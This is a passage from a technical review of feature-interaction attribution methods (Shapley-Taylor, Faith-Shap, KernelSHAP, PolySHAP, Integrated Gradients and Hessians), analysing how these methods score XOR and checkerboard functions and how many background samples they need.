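Shapley-Taylor looks best here because it correctly gives single features a score of zero. It does so because its scores for groups below the maximum order ignore everything that happens in larger coalitions, which Tsai and colleagues consider a weakness. Their example is a task for 11 people. One person alone achieves nothing, and a team of s ≥ 2 people achieves s − 0.2·s(s − 1)/2, because each pair of people may fail to cooperate. All 11 together therefore achieve 0. At order 2, Shapley-Taylor gives zero to every person and every pair. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and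 each pair −0.191, which is close to the 1 and −0.2 in the formula.

But Faith-Shap's scores are not the exact effects in this example either. The rule that one person alone achieves nothing creates interactions of every order up to 11, and the Möbius coefficient of each pair is +1.8. Faith-Shap gives a good short summary of the team's output, but a checkerboard test measures whether a method recovers the exact effects, which no index can do if its order is too low.

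### A claim that single numbers cannot express the interaction

In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) draw a much stronger conclusion from three-way XOR, the smallest board with three active features. Users of pairwise interaction scores often read a positive score as synergy, where two features contribute more together than separately, and a negative score as redundancy, where one feature makes the other unnecessary. The paper argues that no single signed number can distinguish such mechanisms, and that "the fix requires changing the output space, not refining the estimator".

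Their theorem divides the indices into two groups. Shapley-Taylor, Faith-Shap and high-order n-Shapley values give every pair a score of zero, so the interaction disappears. The Shapley interaction index, n-Shapley values of order 2 and kADD-SHAP give each active pair +1/4 or −1/4, which makes a three-way effect look like pairwise effects.

In place of these scores, they propose three numbers per feature, based on how much the feature reduces the model's prediction error. For a coalition C, let L(C) be the average loss when the features outside C are replaced by random draws. Adding feature i to C then brings a gain of L(C) − L(C ∪ {i}). The three numbers are:

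- *uniqueness* U, the smallest gain over all coalitions C
- *redundancy* R, the gain when C is empty, minus U
- *synergy* S, the largest gain over all coalitions, minus the gain when C is empty

In x1 OR x2, with fair bits and both inputs equal to 1, the two features are redundant. With neither feature kept, the output is wrong a quarter of the time. Keeping either one removes the error, and the other then adds nothing, so each feature has U = 0, R = 1/4 and S = 0. In three-way XOR, the loss stays at 1/2 until all three features are kept, when it drops to 0, so each active feature has U = 0, R = 0 and S = 1/2.

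#### The theorem's zeros

For Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap, the zeros in the theorem are correct only at explanation order 3 or higher. The proof assumes that a pair's score does not depend on the Möbius coefficients of larger sets. At order 2 this is false for both indices, whose pair scores on three-way XOR are ±1/6 and ±1/4. Aghilar and colleagues checked the theorem numerically on all 16 inputs of three-way XOR with one spectator and found pair scores of practically zero for the "faithful" family, which Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap can return only at order 3 or higher.

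At that order, though, the explanation also contains a score for the triple, which is exactly +1/2 or −1/2 and expresses the whole effect. The pairs get zero because no pair interacts on its own.

#### The experiment on trained networks

Aghilar and colleagues also trained two-layer neural networks on three-way XOR with one spectator, using five random seeds, and compared their method with five pairwise indices computed by shapiq. Their measure is a "conflation ratio":

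(|U| + |S| + |R|) / |pair score|

Here U describes a single feature, while S and R are versions of synergy and redundancy for a pair of features. The ratio was 319.51 for Shapley-Taylor, 411.14 for the Shapley interaction index and n-Shapley values of order 2, and 411.88 for Faith-Shap and kADD-SHAP. The paper presents these ratios as evidence that the pairwise indices miss most of the structure.

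The experiment's ratios do not fit the theorem. On exact three-way XOR, the numerator is 1/2 for an active pair, so a pair score of 1/4 gives a ratio of 2 and a score of 1/6 gives a ratio of 3. If Faith-Shap's pair scores were zero, as the theorem states, its ratio would be extremely large on a well-trained network and kADD-SHAP's would be near 2, but the two ratios are identical in the experiment.

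The paper does not explain how ratios near 400 arise, but its significance tests suggest a cause. For all five indices, the p-value is 9.31 × 10⁻¹⁰, or 2⁻³⁰, the smallest value a one-sided Wilcoxon test can return for 30 comparisons. Four features form six pairs, which over five seeds gives 30 comparisons, so the comparison probably includes the three pairs that contain the spectator. The correct score for those pairs is zero, and dividing by a number near zero produces a very large ratio. Averaging may also contribute, because the values of +1/4 and −1/4 cancel if signed scores are averaged over inputs before the division, whereas synergy and redundancy are never negative and cannot cancel.

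A high ratio is not evidence of a bad explanation, whatever its cause. An order-3 explanation that correctly gives every pair zero and the triple 1/2 would have an infinite ratio. The ratio also favours the new method by design, because pairwise synergy and redundancy are maxima over coalitions, whereas the Shapley interaction index is an average.

#### What the three numbers leave out

For functions that only return 0 or 1, the exact interaction scores are enough to calculate U, R and S. The Möbius coefficients of all the subsets of a coalition C add up to its value, v(C). Under squared error, the coalition's loss is 1 − v(C) if the correct output is 1, or v(C) if it is 0. All the gains can be calculated from these losses.

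The reverse is not possible. On a board with two or more active features, the loss stays at 1/2 until all of them are present. Each active feature therefore has the same profile, (0, 0, 1/2), on two-way, three-way and ten-way XOR, so the profile identifies the active features but not the order of the interaction. This is a serious limitation for a test of whether a method can recover an interaction of known order.

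The pairwise version has the same fault that the theorem shows in the Shapley interaction index. It scores two features by their largest joint gain over all coalitions of the other features, so on three-way XOR it gives each of the three active pairs a synergy of 1/2, even though no pair interacts without the third feature.

Another of the paper's tests has the same ambiguity. It uses a synthetic dataset with eight features, including a redundant pair, a pair with a two-way interaction and a triple with a three-way interaction. The answer key gives the two-way pair and every pair within the triple the same label, synergistic. The estimates of pairwise synergy had a correlation of 0.91 with this key, and those of uniqueness 0.98. The estimates of redundancy were much less reliable, with correlations of 0.19 for single features and 0.26 for pairs.

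### What holds for explanations limited to pairs

A narrower version of the argument is correct. If an explanation stops at pairs, it cannot show whether a pair score comes from a pairwise interaction or from a larger one. For an example, code three fair bits as signs s1, s2 and s3, each +1 or −1, and define

h = 1/2 + (s1 + s2 + s3)/12 + (s1·s2 + s1·s3 + s2·s3)/4

The function h has no three-way interaction. At the input where all three signs are −1, h and the three-way board both return 1. They also have the same n-Shapley values and Faith-Shap scores of order 2, which are −1/12 for each single feature and 1/4 for each pair. But if one sign changes to +1, the board's output falls to 0, while h's output falls only to 1/6.

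The sign of the score also doesn't reliably distinguish redundancy from synergy. In the OR example, the pair has a score of −1/4, which correctly suggests redundancy. On three-way XOR, every active pair also has a score of −1/4 wherever the output is 0, although the features are purely synergistic. The sign there only reflects whether the model's output is 0 or 1, and swapping those labels would reverse it everywhere.

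Someone who doesn't know the function can notice the problem by changing a third feature while keeping the pair fixed. In a function of order 2, the score of {1, 2} depends only on x1 and x2, but on a three-way board it flips between +1/4 and −1/4 as x3 moves between neighboring cells. Raising the explanation order can also reveal the problem, because n-Shapley values change with the order only if the function contains interactions above the lower order. On the three-way board, the pair scores drop from 1/4 to 0 once the triple has its own score.

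On larger boards, raising the order by one shows that the explanation is incomplete, but not by how much. With seven active features and an output of 1, the n-Shapley value of each active pair goes from 0.083 at order 2 to −0.167 at order 3, and each of the 35 active triples gets 0.1. The new scores are as spurious as the old ones, and they keep changing until the explanation reaches order 7.

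## How many samples does it take to recover a k-way interaction?

The scores in the last section assume exact coalition values. In practice, a program has to estimate each value from a finite background sample, because the interventional value function averages over all possible replacement values. If there are many features, the program also can't evaluate all 2^d coalitions and has to sample them. The two kinds of sampling cause different errors, and adding background rows does not make up for having too few coalitions, or vice versa.

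### The checkerboard experiment

Bordt and von Luxburg measured the error from the background sample. They computed n-Shapley values of order 10 for checkerboards with ten input features, of which k = 2 to 10 were active. At that order every group of features has its own score, so exact coalition values would give 1/2 or −1/2 to the active group and 0 to the other 1,022 groups. They evaluated all 1,024 coalitions, so the background sample was the only source of error. They varied its size from 100 to 1,000,000 rows and repeated the estimate on five random datasets.

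Their plots show each order's share of the estimated effects. This share is the sum of the absolute scores of all groups of that size, divided by the sum over all groups. A perfect estimate would put 100 percent at order k.

For k = 3, small samples produced spurious lower-order effects, but these vanished as the sample grew. For k = 7, the seven-way effect was reliably detectable, but even a million rows were not enough to estimate the function precisely. Estimation became gradually harder as k increased from 2 to 10.

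### Where the error comes from

If a coalition lacks at least one active feature, then on an even board with independent, uniform features, each background row gives an output of 0 or 1 with equal probability. This output has a variance of 1/4, so the average over N rows has a variance of 1/(4N) and a standard error, the typical size of its random error, of 1/(2√N). With 100 rows, the estimated value is typically off by about 0.05.

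The Möbius coefficient of the k active features adds and subtracts 2^k such values. Only the value of the full active group is free of error, because none of its active features need replacing. The errors of the other 2^k − 1 values are uncorrelated, so their variances add up:

standard error = √(2^k − 1) / (2√N)

The formula holds whether or not the coalitions share the same background rows. Each coalition's error depends on the product of the signs of the features it removes, and two different products of independent, balanced signs are uncorrelated, so sharing rows does not make the errors correlated.

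Each additional active feature roughly doubles the number of rows needed for a given precision. The size of the true effect is always 0.5.

| k | Standard error, 1,000 rows | Standard error, 1,000,000 rows | Rows for a standard error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.042 | 0.0013 | 17,500 |
| 7 | 0.178 | 0.0056 | 317,500 |
| 10 | 0.506 | 0.0160 | 2,557,500 |

The estimate can also be written as a count, which makes it easier to see why so many rows are needed when k is large. If the coalitions share their rows, multiplying out the alternating sum shows that a row contributes to the k-way coefficient only if every one of its active features has the opposite sign to the same feature of the input. Such a row contributes 2^k·δ, and every other row contributes nothing. The estimated interaction is therefore

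2^k · δ · (number of rows with all k signs opposite) / N

A random row meets this condition with probability 2^−k. On a ten-way board, a sample of 1,000 rows contains about one matching row on average. There is a 38 percent chance that it contains none, in which case the estimated ten-way effect is exactly zero. One matching row gives an estimate of 0.512, which is almost correct, but two give 1.024, about twice the correct value.

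### Many small errors

At a million rows, the standard error of the seven-way score is only about 1 percent of the effect. The published finding is still that a million rows are not enough for k = 7, because the plots include the scores of all groups, and a seven-way board has 126 smaller groups of active features, each with its own error.

A group of u active features, with u less than k, has a true score of zero and a standard error of √(2^u)/(2√N). The errors are largest for large groups, but there are more groups of medium size. For k = 7, groups of four and five features together account for more than half of the total spurious effect. If the errors are roughly normal, the absolute scores of all the smaller groups add up to about

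0.4 · [ (1 + √2)^k − 1 − 2^(k/2) ] / √N

For k = 7, this comes to 186/√N, or 0.19 at a million rows, so the true effect of 0.5 would make up about 73 percent of the total. The table gives the expected share for other sample sizes, calculated from the same formula with all coalitions using the same rows. These shares are theoretical and were not read from the published plots.

| k | 1,000 rows | 10,000 rows | 100,000 rows | 1,000,000 rows | Rows for a share of 95% |
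|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80% | 92% | 97% | 99% | 24,000 |
| 7 | 8% | 21% | 46% | 73% | 50 million |
| 10 | under 1% | 2% | 6% | 16% | 10 billion |

By this measure, each additional active feature multiplies the required number of rows by almost six, compared with two for the k-way score alone. The interaction can still be easy to detect when its share is low. With 10,000 rows, the seven-way score is about nine times its standard error, and no smaller group has a standard error above 0.04. Picking the largest score would therefore find the right group, even though almost 80 percent of the total absolute score would be spurious.

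This is a minor problem for someone who wants to know which interaction is strongest, but a serious one for someone who adds up the effects at each order to measure how complex a model is.

Random sampling is also avoidable on a checkerboard. For ten features, a background set with one row for each combination of odd and even cells has 1,024 rows and gives every coalition exactly the right value. Someone could use this set to test an interaction index without sampling error, but real datasets usually have no equivalent.

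### Why the coalitions should share their rows

The paper's software draws one background sample and uses it for every coalition. This choice does not affect the standard error of the k-way score, but it determines whether spectator features get spurious effects.

With shared rows, two coalitions that differ only in a spectator have identical estimated values, because the function receives the same active features in both cases. These values cancel as exact values do, so every group containing a spectator scores exactly zero, even with only 100 rows.

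With a new sample for each coalition, the two values would differ by chance and the errors would no longer cancel. Groups with spectators would get spurious scores, and the largest groups would have the largest errors because their coefficients combine the most values. On a three-way board with seven spectators and a million rows, the expected share of the true interaction would fall from 99 percent to about 16 percent. This implementation error could easily be mistaken for a flaw in the index.

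Shared rows also help with ordinary models. If a function is the sum of a checkerboard and a large main effect of some other feature, replacing that feature adds the same amount to the estimated value of every coalition without it, so the amount cancels in the interaction score. If each coalition used a separate sample, these amounts would differ and add noise to the score.

### Shapley values need far fewer samples

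Shapley values are easier to estimate than a k-way interaction. Suppose we add features to a coalition one at a time in random order. On a checkerboard, the value stays at 1/2 until we add the last of the k active features, when it changes by δ. Each active feature is last with probability 1/k, so its average contribution, which is its Shapley value, is δ/k.

With ten active features and 1,000 random orderings, each active feature comes last among the ten about 100 times. But if a program draws coalitions by including each feature with probability 1/2, each coalition contains all ten active features with probability 2^−10, so only about one of 1,000 coalitions would have a value other than 1/2.

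Shapley values are also much less sensitive to the background sample. The Möbius coefficient gives every coalition value a weight of 1 or −1, so the errors accumulate. The Shapley formula gives small weights to the many medium-sized coalitions, so their errors have little effect. The next table shows how many background rows or orderings are needed to reduce the standard error to 10 percent of the true score. The columns for background rows assume that the program evaluates every coalition, and the column for orderings assumes exact coalition values.

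| k | Background rows, k-way score | Background rows, Shapley value | Orderings, Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 700 | 400 | 200 |
| 7 | 12,700 | about 400 | 600 |
| 10 | 102,300 | about 360 | 900 |

A sample large enough to estimate Shapley values precisely may be too small to estimate interactions. With 1,000 background rows, the Shapley values on a ten-way board have a standard error of about 6 percent of their size, while the ten-way interaction has a standard error as large as the interaction itself.

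### What KernelSHAP fits

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in their SHAP paper, estimates Shapley values by regression. It evaluates a sample of coalitions and approximates their values with a linear function:

v(S) ≈ v(∅) + sum of φ_i over the features i in S

KernelSHAP chooses the coefficients φ_i that minimize the weighted squared error over the sampled coalitions, subject to the constraint that they add up to v(all features) − v(∅). A coalition of s of the d features has the weight 1/C(d − 2, s − 1), so very small and very large coalitions count most. With ten features, a coalition of one or nine features has a weight of 1, while a coalition of five has a weight of 1/70. If the sample includes every coalition, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values.

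Even with the correct coefficients, the linear function gives wrong values to coalitions that contain some but not all of a checkerboard's active features. Sampling more coalitions doesn't reduce this error, because no linear function can represent a pure interaction.

Sampling too few coalitions can also give spectators nonzero attributions. Suppose none of the sampled coalitions contains all the active features. Then every value except the full set's is 1/2, and the data don't distinguish active features from spectators. The regression must still make the coefficients sum to δ, so it spreads δ over all d features in a way that depends on which coalitions were sampled. Sampling random orderings avoids this problem because adding a spectator never changes the value.

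The sampling scheme determines how likely this is. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026), in *PolySHAP*, choose the size of a coalition first, with equal probability for each size, and then a random coalition of that size. If the sizes run from 1 to d − 1, the probability that the coalition contains all the active features is

(d − k) / ((k + 1)(d − 1))

With ten active features among 30, about 6 percent of the coalitions sampled under this scheme contain all ten, compared with 0.1 percent when each feature is included with probability 1/2. The difference arises because this scheme samples large coalitions much more often, and they are the most likely to contain every active feature.

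### What PolySHAP adds

PolySHAP adds products of features to the regression. A degree-2 fit has one coefficient for each feature and one for each pair, and a pair's coefficient counts only if the coalition contains both features. Higher degrees add triples and larger groups in the same way. PolySHAP then converts the fitted coefficients into Shapley values by dividing each group's coefficient equally among its members.

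Fitting a higher-degree regression is meant to estimate Shapley values more accurately from the same number of coalitions. Fumagalli and colleagues tested this on 15 explanation tasks with 8 to 101 features, including tabular data, images and text, using 30 inputs per task and at most 20,000 sampled coalitions. Without any special sampling, degree 3 was more accurate than degree 2, which was more accurate than KernelSHAP. The gains were smaller for tasks with 60 or more features, where the limit on coalitions meant the regression could include only a few of the possible triples. A full degree-3 fit for 60 features has 36,050 coefficients and needs at least that many coalitions.

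Even an exact low-degree fit does not recover a higher-order interaction. Fumagalli and colleagues proved that if the fit uses every coalition, its coefficients up to a given degree are the Faith-Shap scores of that order. On a three-way board with an output of 1, these are the −1/12 and 1/4 from the last section, and the conversion to Shapley values gives

−1/12 + (1/2)·(1/4) + (1/2)·(1/4) = 1/6

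which is correct. The pair coefficients are useful as an intermediate step in the calculation, but reading them as interactions would be a mistake. Better Shapley estimates are also no evidence that the fitted pairs or triples exist in the model, since the experiments measured only the accuracy of the Shapley values.

Recovering a seven-way interaction requires a degree-7 fit. With 30 features, a fit that includes every group of up to seven features has about 2.8 million coefficients, so it requires evaluating at least that many coalitions, each averaged over the background sample. If the seven interacting features are already known, the fit needs only their 128 coalitions.

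#### Sampling coalitions in pairs

Many KernelSHAP implementations sample coalitions in pairs, evaluating each coalition along with its complement, the set of features it lacks. Researchers had known for years that pairing makes the estimates more accurate, but they could explain why only in special cases. Fumagalli and colleagues proved that KernelSHAP with paired sampling gives the same Shapley values as a degree-2 PolySHAP fit to the same coalitions, provided there are enough coalitions to determine the degree-2 fit.

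For a two-way checkerboard, paired KernelSHAP returns the exact Shapley values once the sample is large enough for a degree-2 fit, because the fit then matches every coalition value. On boards with three or more active features, sampling coalitions can still leave some error. The researchers observed that a degree-3 fit with paired sampling gives the same estimates as a degree-4 fit, but they have not proved that this pattern continues.

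### Checking the sample size on a real model

The true effects in a trained model are unknown, but a user can increase the sample and see which estimated effects shrink. Bordt and von Luxburg did this for a nearest-neighbour classifier that predicts from US census data whether a person's commute takes longer than 20 minutes. They calculated all the effects for one person with 500 background rows, then 5,000, then all 133,549 observations.

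With 500 rows, the plot contained spurious effects, for example of orders 4 and 5, some of which disappeared at 5,000. Going from 5,000 rows to the full dataset hardly changed the plot. But the plot adds up many individual scores, and these sums are more precise than the scores themselves. Here are four of the scores, with the features numbered from 0 to 9:

| Features | 500 rows | 5,000 rows | 133,549 rows |
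|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.2357 | 0.2478 | 0.2505 |
| 2, 4 | −0.0419 | −0.0534 | −0.0547 |
| 3, 4, 5, 7 | 0.0045 | −0.0030 | −0.0049 |
| 0, 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9 | 0.0052 | 0.0014 | 0.0004 |

With 500 rows, the main effect of feature 7 was already close to its final value. The eight-way score shrank to less than a tenth of its first estimate, so most of that estimate was noise. The four-way score had the wrong sign at first but settled near −0.005, so a small score is not necessarily spurious.

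The standard error is proportional to 1/√N, so ten times as many rows should shrink spurious scores to about a third of their size on average, while real effects should stay roughly the same. A single score can also shrink by chance. Repeating the calculation on several samples of the same size, as in the checkerboard experiment, shows how much each score varies.

The check works poorly when the sample is much too small for the interaction. On a ten-way board, the estimated ten-way effect is exactly zero in 91 percent of samples with 100 rows and 38 percent of samples with 1,000. A user could therefore get zero both times and conclude that there is no ten-way interaction. The scores of smaller groups would be a warning, because they would be large and vary a lot between samples.

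Adding background rows also cannot correct an explanation whose order is too low, because its spurious scores remain even with exact coalition values. If the program evaluates only some of the coalitions, the user should separately increase the number evaluated while keeping the background sample fixed.

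## What do methods that use one baseline or gradients report?

If a method uses a single baseline instead of a background sample, each coalition needs only one run of the model and its value has no sampling error. But a checkerboard can then have effects of every order up to k.

### One baseline

Suppose the baseline has output 0 and every active feature of the input lies in a cell of the opposite parity to the baseline's. Each active feature that moves from its baseline value to its input value then flips the output. A coalition with s active features has the value 1 if s is odd and 0 if s is even, and the Möbius coefficient of a group of s active features is

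m(S) = (−2)^(s − 1)

If the baseline has output 1, all the signs are reversed.

With three active features, each single feature gets 1, each pair gets −2 and the triple gets 4. Moving one feature off the baseline raises the output from 0 to 1. Moving a second returns it to 0, so the pair gets −2 to cancel the two single effects. Moving all three gives an output of 1, but the singles and pairs add up to 3 − 6 = −3, so the triple gets 4. With a balanced background, the triple gets 1/2 or −1/2, and the singles and pairs get zero.

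The coefficients grow quickly with k. On a ten-way board, the ten-way coefficient is −512, and the absolute values of all 1,023 coefficients sum to 29,524, although the output is always 0 or 1.

If the input and the baseline have the same cell parity on an active feature, replacing the input's value with the baseline's doesn't change the output, so the feature appears irrelevant. A random input and a random baseline differ in parity on only about half of the active features. On a ten-way checkerboard, they differ on all ten in one case out of 1,024, so a method that uses a single baseline usually reports an interaction of too low an order.

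Shapley values can vanish altogether. With two active features, each gets 1 − 2/2 = 0. With four, each gets

1 − 3·(2/2) + 3·(4/3) − 8/4 = 0

As features are added one at a time, the output alternates between 0 and 1, so a feature contributes +1 in an odd position and −1 in an even one. If the number of features is even, there are as many odd positions as even ones, so each feature's average contribution is zero. Every active feature then gets the same score as a spectator, although changing any active feature's cell parity would flip the output. This happens whenever the input and the baseline have the same output, which is true of half of all baselines on an even board.

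A pairwise explanation can miss a three-way interaction. On the three-way board, a pair has a joint effect of −2 if the third feature is at its baseline value and +2 if it is at its input value. n-Shapley values of order 2 average these effects and give every pair zero. Faith-Shap also gives every pair zero. Both methods assign 1/3 to each single feature, so three-way XOR appears to have no interactions.

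### Averaging over baselines

Möbius coefficients are linear in the value function, so the coefficients for a background sample are the averages of the coefficients for its rows. The table shows this for XOR of two bits at the input (1, 1).

| Baseline | m(∅) | m({1}) | m({2}) | m({1, 2}) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
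| Average | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | −1/2 |

Each main effect is +1 from one baseline and −1 from another, so it averages to zero. On larger boards, the coefficient of every group smaller than k also averages to zero, because its sign depends on the baseline values of the active features outside the group, and these are balanced. The full group has no active features outside it, so its coefficient keeps the same sign for every baseline and does not average to zero.

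### The synergy function

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, study the Möbius coefficient from a fixed baseline as a function of the input. They call it the synergy function and prove that it is the only way of scoring all groups that meets four conditions:

- The scores of all nonempty groups add up to f(x) minus the baseline output.
- Any group that contains an unused feature scores zero.
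- If a function gives a group a score of zero, adding that function to another one leaves the group's score unchanged.
- A group scores zero if its features have no effect while all the others are at the baseline.

The last condition treats a feature at its baseline value as absent. It also leads to a different definition of a pure interaction, as a function that depends on every feature in the group and is zero whenever any of them is at its baseline value. With a baseline of zeros, the AND of k bits is pure because it equals their product, but XOR is not. With a balanced background, XOR is pure instead, and for two fair bits the interaction accounts for only a third of the variance of AND.

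The values 1, −2 and 4 are therefore correct for what the synergy function measures. A benchmark that accepts only the triple tests for something else, and would count six effects as spurious even if the synergy function were implemented exactly. AND would be a better test of whether a method with a zero baseline can isolate one interaction.

Whether the question makes sense depends on the baseline. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn accept that some models have no input that represents absent features, and that baseline methods may not suit such models. A checkerboard is one of these models, since cell 0 is a value like any other.

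### Integrated Gradients

Gradient methods measure how the output responds to small changes in the input. A checkerboard function is constant inside each cell and jumps at the boundaries, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Its Hessian, the table of second derivatives that describes how the effect of one feature changes with another, is also zero almost everywhere. Explanations based on the gradient or Hessian at the input therefore assign zero to every feature and every pair of features.

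Integrated Gradients, a widely used attribution method, instead adds up the gradient along the straight line from a baseline b to the input x:

φ_i(x) = (x_i − b_i) · ∫ from 0 to 1 of ∂f/∂x_i (b + α(x − b)) dα

If a function is differentiable along the line from b to x, the scores add up to f(x) − f(b). A checkerboard is not differentiable at its jumps. A program that evaluates the checkerboard's gradient at points along the line gets only zeros, even if the output differs between the two ends.

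Replacing the jumps with steep ramps makes the Integrated Gradients scores add up to the correct total, but the individual scores still aren't sensible. Suppose a two-way board has 100 cells per axis, the baseline is (0.005, 0.003) and the input is (0.505, 0.503). The output is 0 at both points. Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, x1 and x2 take turns crossing a boundary, starting with x1, so each crossing by x1 raises the output to 1 and each crossing by x2 lowers it to 0. If the ramps are too narrow to overlap, x1 gets a score of +50 and x2 gets −50. Swapping the two coordinates in both points reverses the signs. The Shapley values from this baseline are zero because they depend only on the outputs at the four corners of the rectangle between the two points, which are all 0.

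A smooth version of XOR is easier to work with:

f(x1, x2) = x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2

The function x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ matches XOR when both inputs are 0 or 1. On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both features equal α, so the derivative with respect to either is 1 − 2α. This derivative falls from +1 to −1 and averages zero, so integrated gradients gives both features a score of zero.

Integrated Gradients scores also depend on how the function behaves between the corners. The function x1 + x2 − 2·x1³·x2 matches XOR at all four corners, but its scores are −1/2 for x1 and +1/2 for x2. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider this sensitivity an advantage. For their example, x1^100·x2, Shapley values split the credit equally, while Integrated Gradients gives x1 100/101 of it. This sensitivity makes sense if the inputs vary continuously. With binary data, intermediate values never occur, so two models with identical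 predictions can get different explanations.

### Integrated Hessians

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, extended the method to pairs by applying Integrated Gradients to its own scores. The result, Integrated Hessians, measures how much feature j contributes to the score of feature i. For two different features, it is

Γ_ij(x) = (x_i − b_i)(x_j − b_j) · ∫∫ αβ · ∂²f/∂x_i∂x_j (b + αβ(x − b)) dα dβ

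with both integrals running from 0 to 1. The main effect Γ_ii is whatever remains of φ_i after subtracting its interactions with all the other features.

The smooth XOR has a constant mixed derivative of −2, and αβ averages 1/4, so Γ_12 = Γ_21 = −1/2. Each feature's Integrated Gradients score is zero, so its main effect is +1/2. The two entries for the pair add up to −1, which cancels the two main effects.

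Janizek and colleagues tested Integrated Gradients and Integrated Hessians on a neural network that represented XOR, using a baseline of zeros. Integrated Gradients gave identical scores to the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1). Integrated Hessians distinguished them by assigning a negative interaction at (1, 1), where either feature alone would have raised the output but both together left it low. The ordinary Hessian, computed at the four inputs, was not useful because the network's output was flat there.

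Many networks pose the same problem as a checkerboard because they use the ReLU function, max(0, x), which makes them piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero wherever those derivatives exist. After training, Janizek and colleagues replaced ReLU with SoftPlus, a smooth function that approximates ReLU more closely as its parameter β increases. For a one-layer network with d inputs, they proved that the number of points needed for an error of ε grows at most in proportion to d·β²/ε, so a closer approximation can require many more gradient evaluations.

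#### Interactions that leak into main effects

The synergy function of the smooth XOR is 1 for each feature and −2 for the pair, while Integrated Hessians gives 1/2 and −1. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn traced the difference to how Integrated Hessians handles products. With a baseline of zeros, it assigns only half of the value of x1·x2 to the pair and a quarter to each feature, even though x1·x2 is a pure interaction by their definition. They proposed a correction that assigns single and pairwise effects directly and uses Integrated Hessians only for terms with three or more features.

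Even after averaging over baselines, Integrated Hessians still assigns part of the pair's interaction to the individual features. At the input (1, 1), averaging over the four corners gives −1/4 for the pair and −1/8 for each feature, although the exact effects are −1/2 for the pair and zero for each feature. The corrected version gives the exact effects.

Three-way XOR also has a smooth form, with coefficients of 1 for each feature, −2 for each pairwise product and 4 for the product of all three. The table compares pairwise explanations of this form at (1, 1, 1), using a baseline of zeros. The pair scores for Integrated Hessians include both Γ_ij and Γ_ji.

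| Method | Each single | Each pair |
|---|---|---|
| n-Shapley values and Faith-Shap | 1/3 | 0 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 1 | −2/3 |
| Integrated Hessians | 4/9 | −1/9 |
| Corrected Integrated Hessians | 13/9 | −10/9 |

The scores in each row add up to 1, as they should, but the methods report pairwise effects of different sizes, and some report none.

### Third-order gradient attributions

Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025), in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, continued the recursion. Applying Integrated Gradients three times gives a score a_ijk for every combination of three indices. They tested it on eight features, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the function

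3·x1·x2·x3 + x4 + x5 + x5·x6 + x6·x7·x8

The researchers fitted a Gaussian process, a flexible regression model, to 500 noisy samples and approximated each integral with 100 points. They report that the second- and third-order attributions recovered the expected structure. Their evidence is a plot comparing the fitted model's scores with those of a perfectly estimated function. The plot supports the claim that the model learned the function well, but it would not reveal a leak, because both sets of scores come from Integrated Gradients and any leak would affect both.

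The leak is larger at order 3 than at order 2. With a baseline of zeros, the entries with three different indices receive 6/27, or 22 percent, of the term x1·x2·x3. Entries with two equal indices, such as a_112, receive 67 percent, and entries with three equal indices, such as a_111, receive 11 percent. Butler and colleagues suggest that a graph could combine a_112 and a_122 into a single link between features 1 and 2. A pure three-way product would then appear mostly as three pairwise links.

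Applying the method k times assigns a fraction k!/k^k of a k-way product to the full group of k features. This fraction is 9 percent for four features, 0.6 percent for seven and 0.04 percent for ten.

The polynomial is also a much easier test than a checkerboard. It is smooth, and its three-way terms have large lower-order effects because the inputs don't have a mean of zero. The three-way interaction accounts for only 1/37 of the variance of x1·x2·x3, so a model can fit the term fairly well without learning that interaction.

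### Saliency methods on logical gates

In the largest of these tests, reported in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) compared 14 methods that score how relevant each input is to a prediction, including Integrated Gradients, KernelSHAP and several based on attention. They built 21 datasets from AND, OR and XOR gates and added inputs that no gate used. They trained 404,880 networks, including those retrained to check the explanations. The main results come from the roughly three quarters of the original networks that reached 100 percent accuracy.

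A method failed on an example if it ranked any input needed for the answer below an unused input. Averaged over all datasets, with both classes weighted equally, Integrated Gradients had the lowest failure rate, at 26 percent. KernelSHAP's rate was 45 percent. The highest rate was 53 percent, for a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network layer by layer. All the methods did poorly on datasets with XOR gates. On datasets with only XOR gates, feature permutation had the best average rank across the study's measures, followed by Integrated Gradients.

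The study defines XOR as "exactly one input is true", which is the same as parity only for two inputs. With four fair bits, only a third of this function's variance comes from the order-4 interaction, and another third comes from main effects. Results for the larger gates are therefore weak evidence about pure interactions.

Schwenke and Atzmueller attribute much of the difficulty with XOR to giving each input a single score, although they expect XOR relations to be rare in practice. But this format alone can't explain the failures on parity. With a balanced background, only unused inputs have an exact Shapley value of zero, so ranking inputs by the size of these values would pass the test. The failures must also involve the baseline, the estimation or the networks. For SHAP, Schwenke and Atzmueller suspect the networks, since a network can classify every example correctly even if its numerical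 output shifts slightly when an unused input changes.

The researchers also used the scores to build simple classifiers and measured how often these agreed with the network. For all 14 methods, agreement was higher with a table of pairs than with a table of single inputs. With KernelSHAP, for example, agreement rose from 51 to 67 percent. This is weak evidence for the value of pairwise explanations, because only four methods produce pair scores. For the other ten, they filled the pair table with copies of the single scores, so the gain came from recording which input values occur together.

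### A gradient ranking that missed part of the group

A model can use an interaction correctly even if a gradient ranking fails to find all of its features. In *Higher-Order Token Interactions via Quantum Attention*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small simulated quantum circuit and several conventional models on artificial genetic data. Each example had 12 genetic sites, and the label was whether an odd or even number of k chosen sites carried a variant. Carriers and non-carriers were almost equally common, so no group of fewer than k sites was informative. Randomly flipping 10 percent of the labels limited the achievable accuracy to about 90 percent.

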